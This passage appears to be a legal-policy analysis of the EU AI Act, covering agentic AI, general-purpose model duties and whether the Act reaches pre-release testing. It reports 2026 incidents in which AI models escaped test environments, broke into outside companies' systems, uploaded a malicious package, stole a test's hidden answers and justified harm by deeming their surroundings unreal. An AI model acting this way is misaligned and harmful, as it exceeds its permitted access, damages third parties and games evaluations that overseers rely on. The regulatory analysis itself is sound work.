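Other critics think the argument over Sections A and B misses the main problem, which is the Act's "product-safety lens" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *Testbed Europe*, 2026). Product safety law works best when a manufacturer finishes a product, such as a gas boiler, states what it is for, has it checked and then sells it. It works less well for a model that thousands of companies adapt to different uses.

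Nannini and colleagues find similar doubts in the legal literature on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. The Act assumes distinct products, stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved, but an agent may use tools that its provider never tested, pass work to another company's agent, or change its behaviour as it gathers information. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts.

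According to Nannini and colleagues, the Act's definition of an AI system covers agents, and its requirements deal with many of the risks in principle. They recommend that providers start by listing all of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A robot maker could do this quite easily, but an AI lab can't list every action that its customers' agents might take.

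Articles 53 to 55 of the Act address this problem by applying to general-purpose AI models regardless of which products they end up in. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* presents this approach as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but questions whether authorities can enforce it and whether it will keep up with the technology. The articles still follow product law in applying to companies that place models on the market, although a very capable model can do harm before then.

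### Models that broke into other companies during tests

This happened several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then stole the hidden answers to the test they were taking.

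Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found that three models had compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

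Anthropic has published the most detailed account. In all four of its incidents, the company told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It registered an account with PyPI, a public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package that fifteen systems installed. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

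Anthropic first described these as mostly operational failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When it recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one test. Two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because a simulation may not show what a model would do in reality.

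No product law in Annex I was relevant to these incidents. The tests didn't involve a machine, a medical device or a car, so a notified body would have had nothing to assess. Expert checks on products could not have prevented the break-ins. A single set of high-risk rules for all products could not have prevented them either, because an internal hacking test isn't a regulated product or one of the uses listed in Annex III. The incidents therefore do little to support either side's main claim in the sectoral debate.

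They do raise a difficulty for product assessment by either route. An assessor who tests a robot assumes that it will behave the same way at work. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and its models often justified harmful actions by saying that their surroundings weren't real. This matters little for a laser scanner that cuts the power, but more if a notified body has to rely on a general model's own decisions about safety, because good behaviour in a test may not carry over to the warehouse.

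The break-ins give the most support to critics of using product safety law as a template. A model's abilities and a poorly isolated test environment caused the harm before any customer had chosen a purpose for the model. Controls that start when a product goes on sale come too late to prevent such harm.

### Does the AI Act cover tests before release?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system goes on the market or into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the exemption covers the OpenAI case, because the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. The exemption would not cover tests of a model that OpenAI was already selling.

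The Commission takes a broader view of its powers. In October 2026, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests went to the makers of the most advanced models. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

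Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made public the legal dispute over whether the Act applies when an AI system escapes from a test, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

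Scannell's reading fits the text better on this point. The Act defines placing on the market as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face. The exception for real-world testing doesn't fit well either. The Act uses that term for planned tests of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory, but the labs had meant to keep these tests isolated.

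A manufacturer that wants to test a high-risk robot in a working warehouse before sale needs a national framework that allows such tests, and must agree a test plan with the authority. Oddly, a lab that believes its hacking test is isolated needs no permission under the AI Act, even if a mistake connects the model to the internet. Other laws, such as those on computer crime and data protection, still apply to the lab.

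The Commission has better arguments that don't depend on treating an escape as a sale. Some duties on model makers make sense only if they cover development. For example, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, and it can learn this before training ends. The legal publisher Lexis+ notes that the Commission's own guidance on general-purpose models recognises duties relating to development.

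The Commission could also use the incidents as evidence about models that a lab already sells, which would not require it to regulate the test itself. If the lab develops and tests those models with the same weak isolation, it may be failing to protect or assess them as Article 55 requires. Once a lab releases a model that broke into other companies during testing, it must take that behaviour into account when assessing the model's risks.

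Anthropic's research model is a harder case, because the company did not intend to release it generally. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that the exemption in Article 2(8) ends once a model is deployed, even if only inside the company. On that reading, a model still in its first tests would be exempt, but the Act could apply once a lab's staff start using it for their ordinary work. Apollo Research says the position of general-purpose models remains uncertain.

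The Commission has not decided whether to open formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that it might do so that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a court rejected that interpretation, lawmakers could bring such tests under the Act only by amending Article 2(8), not by moving product laws between Sections A and B.
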